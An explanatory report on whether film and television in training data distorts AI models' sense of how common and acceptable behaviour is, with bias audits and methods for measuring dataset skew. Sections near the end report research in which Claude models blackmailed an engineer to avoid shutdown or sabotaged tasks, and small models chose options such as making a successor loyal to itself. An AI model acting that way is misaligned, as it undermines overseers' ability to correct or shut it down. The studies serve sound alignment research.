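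The labels for these plots also mix the two kinds of norm. The team asked workers to label behavior in *Plotto* as normative or not, and told them to consider whether it would be surprising in context. That is closer to asking what people commonly do than what they approve of. For example, a robbery is unsurprising in a heist story, but few people would call it acceptable.

The comics reflect American norms. Frazier and colleagues note that somebody could swap the labels to train a model to favor bad behavior. In *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021) later used a classifier of this kind to reward agents for acceptable behavior as well as for completing a task.

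Al Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues (2025) have since added 819 of the strip's images in *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment*. They prefer the comics to stories collected from the internet because internet stories can contain the biases of online communities. But even with simple lessons for children, workers agreed only moderately on which principle each panel illustrated, such as a particular social value from a list of 27.

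### What television clips show about norms

Film and television drama is far more plentiful than moral comics, and some researchers use it as evidence of real norms. In *VideoNorms* (2025, since revised), Varimalla, Xu and colleagues argue that scripted television strongly reflects what a culture expects of people. They cut 15-second clips from four American and four Chinese shows and asked Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro to name a norm that applied to each scene, say whether the characters kept or broke it, and point to evidence in their words and gestures. In an American scene, for example, two people who introduce themselves and shake hands are keeping a norm about greetings.

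Three reviewers from the relevant country then checked and corrected each of Gemini's suggestions. The 511 American and 500 Chinese items required just over 3,000 reviews. The table shows how many of the fields in Gemini's answers the reviewers changed.

| Show | Country | Type | Fields changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Big Bang Theory* | US | Comedy about friends | 18.3% |
| *Suits* | US | Workplace drama | 20.6% |
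| *Friends* | US | Comedy about friends | 23.4% |
| *The Office* | US | Workplace comedy | 26.0% |
| *The Best Partner* | China | Workplace drama | 42.4% |
| *Home With Kids* | China | Family comedy | 46.9% |
| *iPartment* | China | Comedy about friends | 50.0% |
| *Amazing Night* | China | Workplace comedy | 53.4% |

Reviewers changed about twice as much for every Chinese show as for the typical American one. The most likely explanation is that Gemini understood American norms better. But all three reviewers agreed on only 14.2% of the Chinese items, compared with 54.0% of the American ones. With so few reviewers per country, one person's habit of rewriting answers could account for part of the gap.

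For the final benchmark, the team kept 542 items on which the reviewers agreed, or on which four out of five agreed after two more people joined. The characters break the norm in 36.3% of the American items and 17.1% of the Chinese ones. This difference doesn't show that Americans, or American television shows, are ruder, because the items weren't chosen at random. Three of the four shows from each country are comedies, which the team chose partly because comedies contain more violations. Gemini then selected which norms to mention, and the team removed items without enough agreement among reviewers. A third of the American items concern how characters express criticism, compared with 7.1% of the Chinese ones.

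The team also tested seven open video language models. Each model received a clip, its transcript and the norm, and had to say whether the characters kept the norm. The team scored the answers with macro F1, which gives equal weight to kept and broken norms, so a model can't do well by always answering "kept". The best scores were 71.5 out of 100 for the American clips and 64.9 for the Chinese ones. When characters kept a norm, the odds that a model recognized this were 57% higher for the American clips than for the Chinese ones. For American clips, one of the best models scored 69.4 from the transcript alone, so the dialogue provided most of the information it needed. For Chinese clips, the same model did best with the video alone. Larger versions of this model were not reliably better.

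None of this shows whether a model confuses frequency with approval, because the question already states the norm. In VideoNorms, Varimalla and colleagues treat scripted television as reflecting a culture's expectations. This seems to conflict with the concern Sun and colleagues raise about M-SyMoN, that scripted stories will teach a model false expectations.

Both can be right, because they mostly concern different kinds of norm. A sitcom character who insults a dinner guest is funny only if the audience knows that people shouldn't do this. The writers may exaggerate how often people insult their guests and still rely on an accurate sense of what viewers disapprove of. Scripted television is therefore better evidence of what people approve of (injunctive norms) than of what they do (descriptive norms). It is still imperfect evidence of injunctive norms, because friends in a sitcom forgive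 each other by the next episode, and a model might conclude that real colleagues would too.

### The norms GPT-4 finds in film plots

If language models came to approve of drama because it is frequent, this might show in the norms they state for film plots. In *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?*, Liu, Samir and colleagues (2025) collected English Wikipedia plots for 20 films each from China, India, Iran and the United States. The plots cover family life, romance, war, police and prison. For each film, three people with a background in that country wrote three to five rules of thumb, such as "It is immoral to carry on an affair while being married". GPT-4o wrote five rules with no country mentioned and five more when told to answer as someone from that country. Other people from the same countries then rated all the rules.

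GPT-4o's rules were about as accurate as the human ones, averaging at least 3.8 out of 5 in every country. The human rules were significantly more accurate only for China, by 0.2 points. But GPT-4o's rules were more generic, so they may have been accurate partly because people almost anywhere would agree with them. Naming the country made no significant difference.

This is mildly reassuring, because a model trained on a huge amount of text, probably including thousands of film plots, could still extract rules that people accept from dramatic stories. But it is limited evidence about recaps. The researchers removed harmful content from the plots before people saw them, so some of the most relevant crimes may be missing. GPT-4o had also been trained extensively in how to behave, and it could have stated most of these rules without any plot. A small model trained mainly on recaps would have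 neither advantage. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that films may show unusual events too often.

The study found a different problem when the team asked GPT-4o to rate rules instead of writing them. Its default ratings were closest to those it gave when answering as an American and furthest from those it gave when answering as a Chinese person. In the Chinese role, it most often disagreed that "It is bad to work all of the time", although real Chinese annotators moderately agreed. This looks more like the typecasting found in films than the bank robbery problem. The ratings reflected a stereotype of what Chinese people approve of, which didn't appear in the rules the model wrote. The study can't show whether the stereotype came from films, news or something else.

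### Whether heavy viewers make the same mistake

People also watch a lot of fictional crime, so researchers have long asked whether it distorts their beliefs. This field, known as cultivation research, mainly studies how television affects viewers' picture of the world. It includes Hawkins and Pingree's *Using television to construct social reality* (1981), one of the works that Varimalla and colleagues cite in support of their premise. If television does distort viewers' picture of the world, then it doesn't portray the world accurately.

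The communication scholar George Gerbner began this research in the United States around 1970. He and his colleagues asked people questions that had a "television answer", such as whether their chance of being involved in violence in a given week was closer to 1 in 10 or 1 in 100. Heavy viewers were more likely to choose the higher figure and to say that most people can't be trusted.

*Television, Continuity, and Change* (Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan, 2021) combined five decades of studies on many kinds of belief and found that the average effect is small, with a correlation of about 0.1 between watching television and giving answers that match what it shows. If half of all people were heavy viewers and half of all people gave the television answer, a correlation of 0.1 would mean that 55% of heavy viewers gave that answer, compared with 45% of light viewers.

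Researchers disagree about whether television causes even this difference. Doob and Macdonald (1979) surveyed people in different parts of Toronto and found that those in high-crime neighborhoods both watched more television and were more afraid. Once they took neighborhood into account, the overall link between viewing and fear largely disappeared. Fear could also make people stay home and watch more television. Gerbner's side replied that comparing heavy and light viewers understates the effect, because light viewers live among people who have absorbed the same stories. That may be true, but it is hard to test because almost everybody has grown up with television.

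In an experiment by Shrum, Wyer and O'Guinn (1998), heavy television viewers gave higher estimates of the real-life frequency of things that are common on television, but not when the researchers first drew their attention to television as a source of their impressions. People seem able to discount fiction when they think of it, but they often don't think of it. A model might give a better estimate if the prompt includes a reminder that films exaggerate crime, provided it was also trained on data about real life.

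Most of these findings concern the second step of the argument, from frequent on screen to common in life, and offer little support for the third. Gerbner thought that heavy viewers would become frightened and so welcome harsher measures against criminals, not that they would come to approve of crime. If he was right, seeing a lot of crime on screen makes people less tolerant of it, and a model that learned from these viewers' opinions could overestimate the number of robberies and still recommend long sentences for robbery.

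## Film and television in commercial training data, and the effects documented so far

Outsiders rarely know how much fiction a commercial AI model was trained on. Journalists have found film and television dialogue in widely used training datasets, and audits have found strong stereotypes in generated video, but nobody appears to have shown that the fiction caused the stereotypes. The best evidence that stories can change a model's behavior comes from language models and concerns stories about AI, not crime.

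Evidence that training data has skewed a model is weakest when it shows only a skew in the model's output, which could also come from people's ratings of that output or from the wording of the prompts. The evidence is stronger if researchers trace the skew to the training data, for instance by finding the same pattern there. It is strongest if they alter the data and the skew changes.

### Subtitles, YouTube videos and studio deals

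In November 2024, Reisner reported in The Atlantic's *There’s No Longer Any Doubt That Hollywood Writing Is Powering AI* that Apple, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, Salesforce, Bloomberg and other companies had trained AI on OpenSubtitles, a dataset containing dialogue from more than 53,000 films and 85,000 television episodes. The dataset covers every winner of the Oscar for Best Picture from 1950 to 2016, according to TheWrap's *WGA Calls on Studios to Take ‘Immediate Legal Action’ on AI Companies*. Nieman Lab's *Thousands of documentaries are fueling AI models* (2025) reports that it also contains subtitles for nonfiction, including Ken Burns's documentaries and the BBC's *Panorama*.

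OpenSubtitles originally served translation software. The A.V. Club's *AI is training itself on Hollywood's subtitles more than its scripts* explains that developers of language models value it because subtitles capture the rhythm of conversation. But subtitles preserve only part of a film, so they might include a robber shouting at customers to lie down but not the gun, and they leave out the arrest unless somebody talks about it. They do keep many of the characters' judgements, including the expressions of shame that Rai and colleagues extracted.

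In a later investigation, Reisner found more than 15.8 million YouTube videos in at least 13 datasets that AI developers share, according to Briefly's *At Least 15 Million YouTube Videos Have Been Snatched by AI Companies*. No Film School's *Big Tech Scraped Nearly 16 Million YouTube Videos to Train AI* quotes Reisner's list of companies that have trained AI on these datasets, including Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Nvidia, Runway, ByteDance, Snap and Tencent.

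Some of this material is clearly factual. Nearly a million of the videos are how-tos, and Creator Handbook's *Tool reveals how many YouTube videos are used in AI training* counts almost 50,000 from TED and more than 33,000 from the BBC. Together these make up at most 7% of the total. The rest could contain a great many movie recaps, but these figures don't include a count of them.

A video's presence in a dataset doesn't prove that a company trained a product on it. The Atlantic's *Search Millions of YouTube Videos Used to Train Generative AI* (2025) warns that companies may have left some videos out, and Nieman Lab (2025) adds that some of the training was for research. Datasets can also include a video's captions without the video. Willison (2024) notes in *Apple, Nvidia, Anthropic Used Thousands of Swiped YouTube Videos to Train AI* that the Pile, an older text collection, contains captions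 from about 170,000 YouTube videos. The captions of a recap are a plot summary, so they would give a language model only the narrator's account of, for example, a robbery.

In September 2024, Lionsgate agreed to let Runway train a custom video model on its film and television library. In June 2025, Disney and Universal sued Midjourney, which makes an image generator, alleging that it had trained on their work without permission. The Writers Guild of America had earlier urged studios to take legal action over the use of subtitles to train AI. A license or lawsuit can establish that a model was trained on films, but it doesn't necessarily show how much of the training data they make up.

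Developers seldom disclose how much of their training data comes from film and television. OpenAI told WIRED that it studies how to change the training data of Sora, its text-to-video model, to reduce bias, but declined to give details. Outsiders would need to know which films Sora was trained on, how much weight each had, which captions accompanied the clips and what OpenAI filtered out before they could tell whether films had distorted how Sora depicts crime.

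### Stereotypes in generated video

WIRED reporters wrote 25 short prompts and had Sora generate ten videos for each (*OpenAI's Sora Is Plagued by Sexist, Racist, and Ableist Biases*, 2025). The table shows some of the results.

| Prompt | Result in ten videos |
|---|---|
| A pilot | No women |
| A flight attendant | Ten women |
| A college professor | All men |
| A disabled person | Ten people in wheelchairs, none of them moving |
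| A fat person running | Seven people who clearly weren't fat |
| An interracial relationship | Seven Black couples and one white couple |
| A white person running | Four Black runners in white clothes |

CEOs, political leaders and religious leaders were also all men, while nurses, receptionists and childcare workers were all women. In the videos about jobs, half the women smiled and none of the men did. Contrary to the usual pattern, half the political leaders had darker skin, and four of the ten families having dinner appeared to have two fathers.

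Ten videos per prompt can reveal only large skews. If one in ten real pilots is a woman, a representative model would produce ten male pilots about 35% of the time. But about half of American college teachers are women, so a representative model would produce ten male professors in only about one of every 1,000 sets of ten videos.

The stereotypes WIRED found in Sora's videos didn't necessarily come from fiction. Several researchers told the reporters that the videos looked like stock footage, the generic clips that companies buy for advertisements, and suggested that Sora may have learned from a lot of it. Sora's religious leaders also differ from those in recent American films, where Lauzen found many women among the clergy in major roles, though that finding may rest on very few characters.

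Academic audits also found bias in Sora. *Gender Bias in Text-to-Video Generation Models* (Nadeem, Sohail and colleagues, 2025) reported significant gender bias in Sora's responses to both neutral and stereotypical prompts. *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (Sun, Saxon and colleagues, 2026) used far more videos than WIRED did. Sun and Saxon's team is different from the one that built M-SyMoN.

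They generated 3,660 five-second videos, including 30 for each of 17 occupations, with prompts such as "A video of the face of a nurse on a gray background". They used CLIP to represent each video by the average of 20 frames. They then subtracted each video's average similarity to videos of women from its average similarity to videos of men, much as Khadilkar and colleagues did with words. To get an effect size for each occupation, they divided its average result by the standard deviation. The effect sizes closely followed the percentage of American workers in each occupation who are men, with a correlation of 0.93. The equivalent correlation for white workers was 0.83.

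Sora can show too many men in an occupation even when the correlation is high. Human raters saw men in more than 27 of the 30 videos for doctors, engineers and software developers, although well over a third of American doctors are women. The correlation also doesn't rule out films as a source. If films usually cast men in the jobs that men usually hold, a model trained on films would show the same pattern as one trained on photographs of workplaces.

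The team's result closest to crime comes from comparing videos of European Americans and African Americans with pleasant and unpleasant scenes. They generated the unpleasant scenes from ten words, including "murder", "abuse" and "filth". The videos of European Americans were closer to the pleasant scenes, with an effect size of 1.13 (above 0.8 counts as large). But murder was only one of the ten words, and CLIP may partly have picked up visual features such as dark lighting. Work clothes similarly distorted some of the team's scores for jobs.

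All three investigations of Sora show only a skew in its output, the weakest grade of evidence, because the researchers couldn't inspect its training data. They tested the original Sora, which OpenAI has since followed with Sora 2.

### Whether asking for a story adds stereotypes

If models have learned that stories contain more stereotypes than real life, they might produce more stereotypes when asked for a story. *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (2026) provides some evidence by comparing photos, storyboards and comics. The prompts refer to people as "one" and "the other", so the model must either choose who is who or leave it open. The table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 with English prompts. The last column is calculated from the other two.

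| Format | Stereotyped | Neutral | Stereotyped, as a share of images that weren't neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | 17.7% | 67.7% | 55% |
| Storyboard | 29.0% | 34.8% | 44% |
| Comic | 40.3% | 16.4% | 48% |

Comics were more than twice as likely as photos to be stereotyped, mainly because far fewer of them were neutral. Among the images that were not neutral, the stereotyped share was slightly lower for comics than for photos. The same was true of GPT-Image-1.5 and Google's Nano Banana 2. A comic usually has to show who does what, while a photo can show two people standing together. The comic format may therefore expose stereotypes that the model already had, whether or not it learned them from fiction.

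### Tracing the skew and changing it

*FAIRT2V* (2026) traces gender skew in open text-to-video models to the text encoder, the component that turns a user's prompt into numbers to guide the video. The researchers generated 100 videos for each of 16 occupations from prompts of the form "A nurse is working". The share of men and women in the videos closely followed the gender associations in the encoder's numbers. A video model can therefore show a stereotype that its encoder learned from text, even if its training footage is balanced. That text might include film synopses, but the finding doesn't show which data shaped the encoder.

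Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *From Preferences to Prejudice*, compared models' output with training data. They generated videos of a "person" doing 42 ordinary things, such as baking or reading, sometimes specifying an ethnicity, and used other models to label the videos. They also examined WebVid-10M, a dataset of stock clips used to train the two basic models in their study. The percentages below are converted from the team's bias scores.

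| | WebVid-10M | ModelScope | VideoCrafter-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, as a share of men and women | about 44% | 74% | 88% |
| White people, as a share of people with an identified ethnicity | 39% | 91% | 83% |

The male skew can't have come from these clips, since women slightly outnumber men in them. Cai and colleagues suspect it came from the image models that developers built the video models on. White people are over-represented in the clips, compared with an even split between seven ethnic groups, and much more so in the output. This looks like bias amplification. However, the team could identify ethnicity in only 67,081 clips, compared with 469,153 for gender. If they relied on captions, reporting bias may have affected the result, because caption writers often don't mention that somebody is white.

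Cai and colleagues then changed a video model's gender skew by altering the preference data used to tune it. Developers often improve a video model with a reward model, a program that learns from people's choices between pairs of images and then scores the video model's output. The team made 2.94 million pairs of generated images, with a man in one image and a woman of the same ethnicity doing the same thing in the other. They trained one reward model to score the image of the man higher in every pair and another to score the image of the woman higher. Before this tuning, men made up 90% of the people in the video model's output. Tuning with the first reward model raised their share to 98%, and tuning with the second lowered it to 65%.

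This is the strongest grade of evidence, but it concerns preferences between generated images, not fiction. In one widely used set of real human choices, people preferred images of men for 18 of the 26 activities with enough data. Ordinary ratings can therefore introduce a skew after the main training, so removing every film from a training set wouldn't guarantee balanced videos.

### Judging home-security footage

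In *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024) showed GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet home-security footage from Amazon's Ring cameras and asked whether a crime was happening and whether to call the police. The models often recommended calling the police when the footage showed no crime, and their recommendations varied with the racial makeup of the neighborhood.

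This behavior might come from training on too many thrillers, from caution, or from treating a question about the police as a hint of danger. The researchers did not trace the errors to fiction or any other training data, so this too is evidence only of a skew in the output. All three models are several generations old, and newer ones may respond differently. No later study appears to have linked such recommendations to films.

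### Changing the stories a model reads about AI

The closest causal evidence comes from experiments on text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained language models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens and varied what the text said about AI. For one model, they filtered out most discussion of AI, including mentions of science fiction characters such as HAL 9000. For others, they added artificial documents, making up about 1% of the training text, in which AI systems behaved badly or well in difficult situations.

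The team then told each model that it was an AI and had it choose between a good option and a bad one in 4,174 dilemmas, such as whether to make its successor loyal to the model or to its developers. The added documents covered the same scenarios as the questions based on articles, but the team wrote none for the questions based on textbooks.

| Training text | Bad choices, article questions | Bad choices, textbook questions |
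|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7% | 39.6% |
| Most text about AI removed | 30.9% | 21.7% |
| Badly behaved AI added throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% |
| Badly behaved AI added only at the end | 73.5% | 67.9% |
| Well-behaved AI added throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% |

This is the strongest grade of evidence because the team changed the text and the models' choices changed. Guessing would produce 50% bad choices, so the rise from 44.7% to 50.8% could mean only that the model had weaker preferences. The 73.5% figure is clearer evidence that it had learned to prefer bad behavior.

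The effect of bad examples changed again after the team trained the models to be helpful and safe assistants. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text made bad choices on 33.5% of the article questions, compared with 20.9% for the model whose training included examples of badly behaved AI throughout. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier for later training to correct. But when the bad examples came only at the end of the main training, the rate stayed high, at 42.6%. The result therefore depended on the timing of the bad examples and the later training, not just the number of examples.

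The added documents included science fiction and movie plot summaries, but also research papers, news articles and textbook chapters. In a separate test, Tice and colleagues used only stories, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful AI companion. The stories worked much less well than the targeted documents, possibly because much of their text was about scenery and plot, or because the targeted documents closely resembled the test questions. All the models were small, at 6.9 billion parameters, and the team trained each version only once.

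### Anthropic's explanation for blackmail

In tests with fictional scenarios, Anthropic's commercial Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic has blamed stories for this behavior. Euronews (2026) quotes the company as saying that the original source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

In Anthropic's technical account, *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think that Claude's safety training had left gaps. They think Claude treated the blackmail test as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as it expected an AI in such a story to behave, an expectation it most likely learned from science fiction. In one of their tests, which involved sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

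To change the expectation, they trained models on new stories about admirable AI systems. The stories were clearly fictional and weren't about blackmail. In one experiment, a large set of these stories, combined with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In another, adding about 12,000 stories to a set of training documents reduced blackmail and similar misbehavior by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

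These experiments show that good stories can reduce bad behavior, but not that bad stories caused it. To test whether they did, Anthropic would have to remove the science fiction from the original training text and train the model again. Tice and colleagues did something similar with their small models, but their filter also removed factual discussion of AI.

Stories helped more in Anthropic's experiments than in those of Tice and colleagues. Anthropic used larger models, and many of its stories described a character's reasoning and feelings as well as its actions. In training without stories, Kutasov and colleagues found that examples in which the model avoided misbehaving reduced the misbehavior rate from 22% to 15%, while examples that also discussed its values and ethics reduced it to about 3%. If reasons also matter in depictions of crime, a narrator who explains why a robbery is wrong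 may influence a model more than several robberies shown without comment.

### What carries over to human norms in video

Experiments on AI text found that a small part of the training data can change a model's behavior, and that a model can learn from a story even when it recognizes it as fiction. Both findings probably apply to films as well. The first matters because fiction may be only a small part of a commercial dataset. Assuming 9,000 words per film and 4,000 per television episode, the dialogue in OpenSubtitles comes to about 800 million words, or roughly 0.2% of the amount of text that Tice and colleagues used for each model. But the documents they added were all about the behavior they tested, while only a fraction of film dialogue is about crime.

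The comparison with human norms is weaker because stories about AI describe a role that the model itself plays. When a user tells a model that it is an AI, it draws on what it has learned about AIs. A heist film describes human robbers, so a model could learn from it to expect robberies in banks without becoming more likely to help with one. The experiments also measured the models' choices, not their estimates of how common such behavior is or whether people approve of it.

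Fiction should also mislead a large model more easily about AI than about bank robbery. For most of the past century, nearly all descriptions of highly capable AI systems were fictional, so text from that period offers a model little else to learn from. Text about bank robbery also includes crime statistics, laws and condemnations of theft.

Nobody appears to have tested directly whether training on movie recaps makes a model treat crime as more common or more acceptable. The audits of generated video don't answer the question, because they used prompts about pilots, nurses and people baking cookies. They didn't test whether a model adds a crime to an open-ended scene, such as a man walking into a bank.

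## Measuring the skew in a dataset

Researchers can download M-SyMoN's recaps from YouTube and count the robberies in them, although nobody appears to have published such a count. They would first decide what the data is for, then choose a reference distribution and a unit of counting. Next they would label the events, estimate each type's share of the dataset with a margin of error, and compare that share with the reference. They should choose the reference before they see the counts, so that they can't pick whichever one produces the most striking ratio.

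### What the data should match

A large over-representation ratio is a problem only if somebody uses the dataset to judge how often things happen. M-SyMoN's main task is matching clips to sentences, and a version with realistic frequencies would test that poorly. If only one bank visit in a million were a robbery, 13,166 recaps would almost certainly contain none, and a model that couldn't recognize a robbery would score as well as one that could. For a story-understanding benchmark, it makes more sense to compare the recaps with the films people watch. If a company trained a model on the same recaps to interpret security footage, real bank visits would be the right comparison.

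A third possible target is equal shares. In *REVISE*, a tool for auditing image datasets, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020) point out that some dataset builders copy the natural frequencies of objects, while others deliberately over-represent rare objects to get roughly equal numbers of each. Cai and colleagues also scored video models against an even split between men and women, but they call this target a diagnostic benchmark, not a claim about how the world is or should be.

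### Choosing a reference distribution

If skew is measured against real life, the reference data depend on the kind of event, and none of the usual sources fits a film dataset exactly.

| Reference | What it records | Why films don't fit it |
|---|---|---|
| Time-use surveys | How people spend an ordinary day | Films skip most of the day |
| Crime statistics | Offenses known to the police | Films also show crimes that nobody reports |
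| Labor statistics | How many people hold each job | Many characters have no known job |
| Census data | Who lives in a country | Stories may take place elsewhere or in another century |

In the American Time Use Survey, interviewers ask people to describe everything they did on one day. This works well for cooking or commuting, but a few thousand days will almost certainly include no bank robbery. Police figures are better for rare crimes, as long as victims usually report them. Banks usually report robberies, but many victims of domestic violence don't go to the police, so police figures would make films appear to exaggerate domestic violence more than they do.

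Labor statistics are also a flawed baseline because they measure how many people do a job, not how often other people meet them. An emergency doctor sees thousands of patients a year, while a programmer may meet few strangers. A realistic film about a sick man would therefore have a far larger share of doctors among its characters than the workforce does.

M-SyMoN also mixes stories from many countries and periods, and some are fantasies for which no statistics exist. Researchers could limit the comparison to stories set in the present-day United States, or use several references and report the range. Even within one dataset, the result depends on the comparison group. Wang and colleagues found that ovens in COCO, a widely used image dataset, were less common than the median type of object but about twice as common as the average appliance.

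### Choosing the unit

In the earlier bank example, the same recaps can over-represent robbery by a factor of 2,300 or 200,000, depending on the unit. The result also depends on whether repeat appearances by the same person are counted. *SONIC-O1* (2026), a test for models that process video and sound, counts how often demographic groups appear across its test items. One person can be counted several times, so the paper describes the result as exposure, not a census of participants.

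Four recaps of the same heist story could count as one robbery, four robberies or two dozen robbery scenes. Counting each story once shows which stories recap makers choose. Counting clips or sentences is better for estimating what a model learns, because the model trains on every repetition.

### Labeling the events

The easiest way to find robberies is to search the narration for words such as "rob" and "heist". This finds "They rob the bank", but it also returns "The war robbed him of his childhood" and misses "He points a gun at the teller and leaves with the cash". Semantic role labeling, which identifies who did what to whom, can show whether a bank is the victim of a robbery or is described as robbing a man of his savings. On its own, it doesn't show whether a gang that plans a robbery carries it out.

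A language model that reads the whole narration can use this context, and researchers could use it to label whether a robbery happens, fails or remains a plan. But the model may recognize a famous film and label a robbery that the recap leaves out, so researchers should first remove titles and characters' names.

Action recognition models label the video itself, usually by sorting clips into a fixed list of actions. They might detect someone pointing a gun but miss the robbery, which extends over many of M-SyMoN's short clips. They may also make more mistakes with some groups than with others. *Identifying Ethical Biases in Action Recognition Models* (2026) describes a test for this that uses computer-generated people. If a model were more likely to label the same movements as an attack when the man was dark-skinned, auditors would mistake the model's bias for bias in the films.

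Researchers can also turn a video's images into text before they label it. *Unbiasing through Textual Descriptions* (Shvetsova, Nagrani and colleagues, 2025) used one model to describe eight frames from each video and another to extract the objects, activities and verbs from the descriptions. Seven people checked 761 of the extracted objects and confirmed that 87.6% were visible. The team judged that 6% were hallucinations and that most of the rest were smaller errors or mistakes by the people checking. They checked only objects that the models had listed, so the result doesn't show how many the models missed.

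### When the narration and the picture disagree

Recap narrators often mention things the picture doesn't show, such as characters' intentions. Sun and colleagues found that such gaps in SyMoN also arise when narrators state the result of what is on screen, summarize a conversation while two people talk, or rely on a symbol, such as a character sitting in the headmaster's chair to show that she now runs the school.

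To estimate the size of the gap, Sun and colleagues showed people two consecutive clips and asked which came first. Some saw only the video, while others also had the narration. The researchers assumed that people who don't know the order guess correctly half the time. Those who saw only the video got 17.2% of the pairs wrong, which implies that they didn't know the answer for 34.4%. Both groups were wrong on the same 2.7% of pairs. Two independent guesses are both wrong a quarter of the time, so neither group knew the answer for about 10.8%. The narration therefore failed to help in 10.8 ÷ 34.4, or 31.4%, of the cases where people needed it.

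The same calculation gives 22.9% for the audio descriptions in LSMDC and 69.9% for the one-sentence descriptions in Condensed Movies. These figures measure only whether the words help people put clips in order, not the share of events missing from the picture. The SyMoN figure depends on only about 27 pairs that both groups got wrong.

An audit should therefore label the narration and the picture separately. A language model trained on the subtitles learns only from the narration, while a model trained to match clips with text learns from both, including the mismatches. Timing is a poor guide to which clip shows a robbery. Sun and colleagues found that only 44.9% of timing-based matches in M-SyMoN agreed with human matches, and only 34.0% in Spanish. Commentary can also mislead a classifier, which could easily count a narrator's joke about robbing a bank as a robbery. Workers marked 8.9%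 of sampled SyMoN sentences as commentary.

### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

When an event is rare, even a small rate of false alarms can swamp the real cases. To correct for this, researchers need to know the classifier's sensitivity, the share of recaps with a robbery that it flags, and its specificity, the share of recaps without one that it correctly leaves unflagged. They can estimate both by having people label a calibration set. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the relationship:

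*flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)*

The first part is the robberies that the classifier finds, and the second is its false alarms. Solving for the true share gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

*true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)*

Suppose a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97 flags 300 of 5,000 recaps (6%) for bank robbery. The estimated true share is 0.03 ÷ 0.87, or 3.4%, which is about 172 recaps. The classifier finds about 155 of them and wrongly flags about 145 others, so nearly half of the flagged recaps contain no bank robbery.

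Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply this correction to language models that grade other models' answers. They show that the uncorrected figure is too high when the true share is below a certain threshold and too low when it is above it:

*threshold = (1 − specificity) ÷ (2 − sensitivity − specificity)*

In the robbery example, the threshold is 23%. A classifier equally accurate for all events would therefore overcount rare events, such as robberies, and undercount very common ones, such as conversations. This error follows the same pattern as the skew the researchers are trying to measure, so uncorrected counts could make a dataset look more dramatic than it is.

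### The margin of error

The uncertainty comes from both the recaps and the calibration set. Lee and colleagues give this approximate variance:

*variance = [F(1 − F) ÷ n + (1 − T)² × Sp(1 − Sp) ÷ m₀ + T² × Se(1 − Se) ÷ m₁] ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)²*

Here *F* is the flagged share, *T* the corrected share, *Se* the sensitivity, *Sp* the specificity and *n* the number of recaps. The calibration set has *m₀* recaps without a robbery and *m₁* with one. To make the interval more reliable for small samples, Lee and colleagues add a few imaginary successes and failures to each count before computing it. The table shows the results for the robbery example with three invented calibration sets.

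| Calibration recaps with a robbery | Calibration recaps without one | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | 0.7% to 5.5% |
| 1,000 | 300 | 0.7% to 5.4% |
| 100 | 1,200 | 2.1% to 4.8% |

Labeling 900 more recaps that contain a robbery barely narrows the interval, while labeling 900 more that don't almost halves its width. Most recaps contain no robbery, so a small error in the specificity changes the estimate a lot. Lee and colleagues suggest labeling a small pilot set first and using the results to decide how to divide the remaining labeling between the two groups.

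These intervals assume that the recaps are independent, but several may retell the same heist. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written reviews of scientific papers, used the same correction on data with a similar problem. The researchers recalculated the estimate 10,000 times, each time drawing 82 whole papers at random, with repeats allowed, and varying the sensitivity and specificity. They took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Researchers studying recaps could draw whole films or channels in the same way.

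### Comparing the result with real life

Suppose again that each recap follows 20 characters for a month. At the real American rate, roughly 0.00088% of such groups would experience a bank robbery. The over-representation ratio is then 3.4% ÷ 0.00088%, or about 3,900. With the smallest calibration set, the interval is about 800 to 6,300. Without the correction, the ratio would be 6,800.

The interval covers only sampling error. The assumption that a recap covers a month rather than a day still matters more than the classifier's mistakes. Researchers could summarize many events at once with the KL divergence, but it barely reflects rare events, so they should also report individual ratios.

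Comparing recaps with another dataset is riskier, because the classifier may not be equally accurate on both. Suppose the same classifier flags robberies in 4% of a set of documentaries, where its specificity is 0.99. The true share is 3.4%, the same as in the recaps. If the researchers reused the specificity of 0.97 from the recaps, they would get 1.1% and wrongly conclude that robberies are three times as common in the recaps.

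Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that this kind of mistake can reverse a comparison. In one test on biology questions, using the same calibration for two models made the better one look worse, with high apparent confidence. The risk grows as the sum of sensitivity and specificity approaches 1, because the correction then divides by a number close to zero. Researchers should therefore label some videos from each dataset by hand.

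The correction also assumes that there is a right answer, so it can't recover a true share when people disagree about the labels. The assumption is reasonable for most robberies but much less so for a person's ethnicity. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) automatically labeled the apparent gender and ethnicity of almost 200 million people in a huge image dataset. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, two human annotators agreed on ethnicity at 0.65, and with the classifier at 0.64.

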